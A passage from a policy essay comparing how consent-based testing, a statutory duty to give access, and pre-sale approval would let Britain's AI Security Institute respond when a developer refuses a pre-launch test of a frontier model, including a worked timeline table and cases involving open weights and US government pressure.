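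National security adds secrecy that the older regulators seldom faced. A published account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, so testers have good reason to withhold it. Constantin reports that MI6 also works with the AI companies, a complication no drug company had to consider when it sent its toxicity data to the Dunlop Committee. A developer refused approval on secret evidence would find it hard to contest the decision. British courts can consider such evidence in closed hearings, but the company's own lawyers could not attend. The right to be given reasons for a refusal helped make the Medicines Act acceptable, and an AI regulator might be unable to offer that right in the most important cases.

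### One refusal under three laws

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a closed model worldwide on 1 June. On 1 May AISI asks for a version without safeguards. On 8 May the company refuses because it considers its own tests sufficient. No government has told it to refuse.

The outcome depends on which of three systems Britain has. Under the first, today's system, developers consent to testing. Under the second, a developer must give 30 days' notice of a British launch and provide access within seven days of a request. Under the third, a developer may not sell a frontier model in Britain without a regulator's approval, which takes up to 30 days. These time limits are hypothetical.

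| Date | Consent | Duty to notify and give access | Approval before sale in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | AISI asks for the model | The company gives notice of its launch; AISI demands access | The company must apply now to be sure of a June launch |
| 8 May | The company lawfully declines | The company breaks the law; the regulator can order access and start fining it | The company breaks no law, but has no approval |
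| 1 June | The model goes on sale everywhere | The model goes on sale everywhere, unless the regulator can suspend sales | The model goes on sale everywhere except Britain |
| After launch | AISI can test the customer version and publish what it finds | The company pays, appeals or gives in | The company applies or stays out; customers press ministers for an exemption |

When testing requires consent, a company that refuses risks only its reputation. AISI can tell ministers about the refusal, and a minister can complain in public, as Narayan did in general terms in October. Testers can sign up as customers on 1 June, but the company's safeguards will block some of what they want to measure.

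A company could still refuse access despite the duty to give it, though refusing would be expensive. If the company appeals and the case takes six months, AISI receives the model in December, when the company may be about to withdraw it from sale. Parliament could let the regulator suspend British sales of a model while its developer is refusing access. Developers that gave access could still launch on time. But stopping a launch because AISI found something alarming would require a separate power.

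If companies need approval before they can sell a model, AISI doesn't need to chase them for cooperation. A company that earns £600 million a year in Britain would lose about £50 million for each month without approval, which is probably far more than helping with a test would cost. But British customers would also go without the model during that time, even if the company applied in good time and the regulator caused the delay.

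If a company publishes an open-weight model's parameters on a foreign website, anyone in Britain can download them within the hour. Neither a duty to give the regulator access nor an approval requirement can then get the parameters back. The duty still helps if the company has British revenue that the regulator can threaten, and the approval requirement still keeps an unapproved model off British cloud services.

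Finally, suppose the model is closed and the White House has asked the company to refuse the test. If testing depends on consent, AISI loses its early test, as it did in September, and British customers can still buy the model once it is on general sale. Under the duty to give access, the company must refuse one government, and it will probably refuse Britain, which, unlike the US, cannot shut down its business worldwide. Under a strict approval law, British customers go without the model until the White House withdraws its request. A minister with the power to waive the test temporarily could prevent that, but each waiver would let a model into Britain untested.
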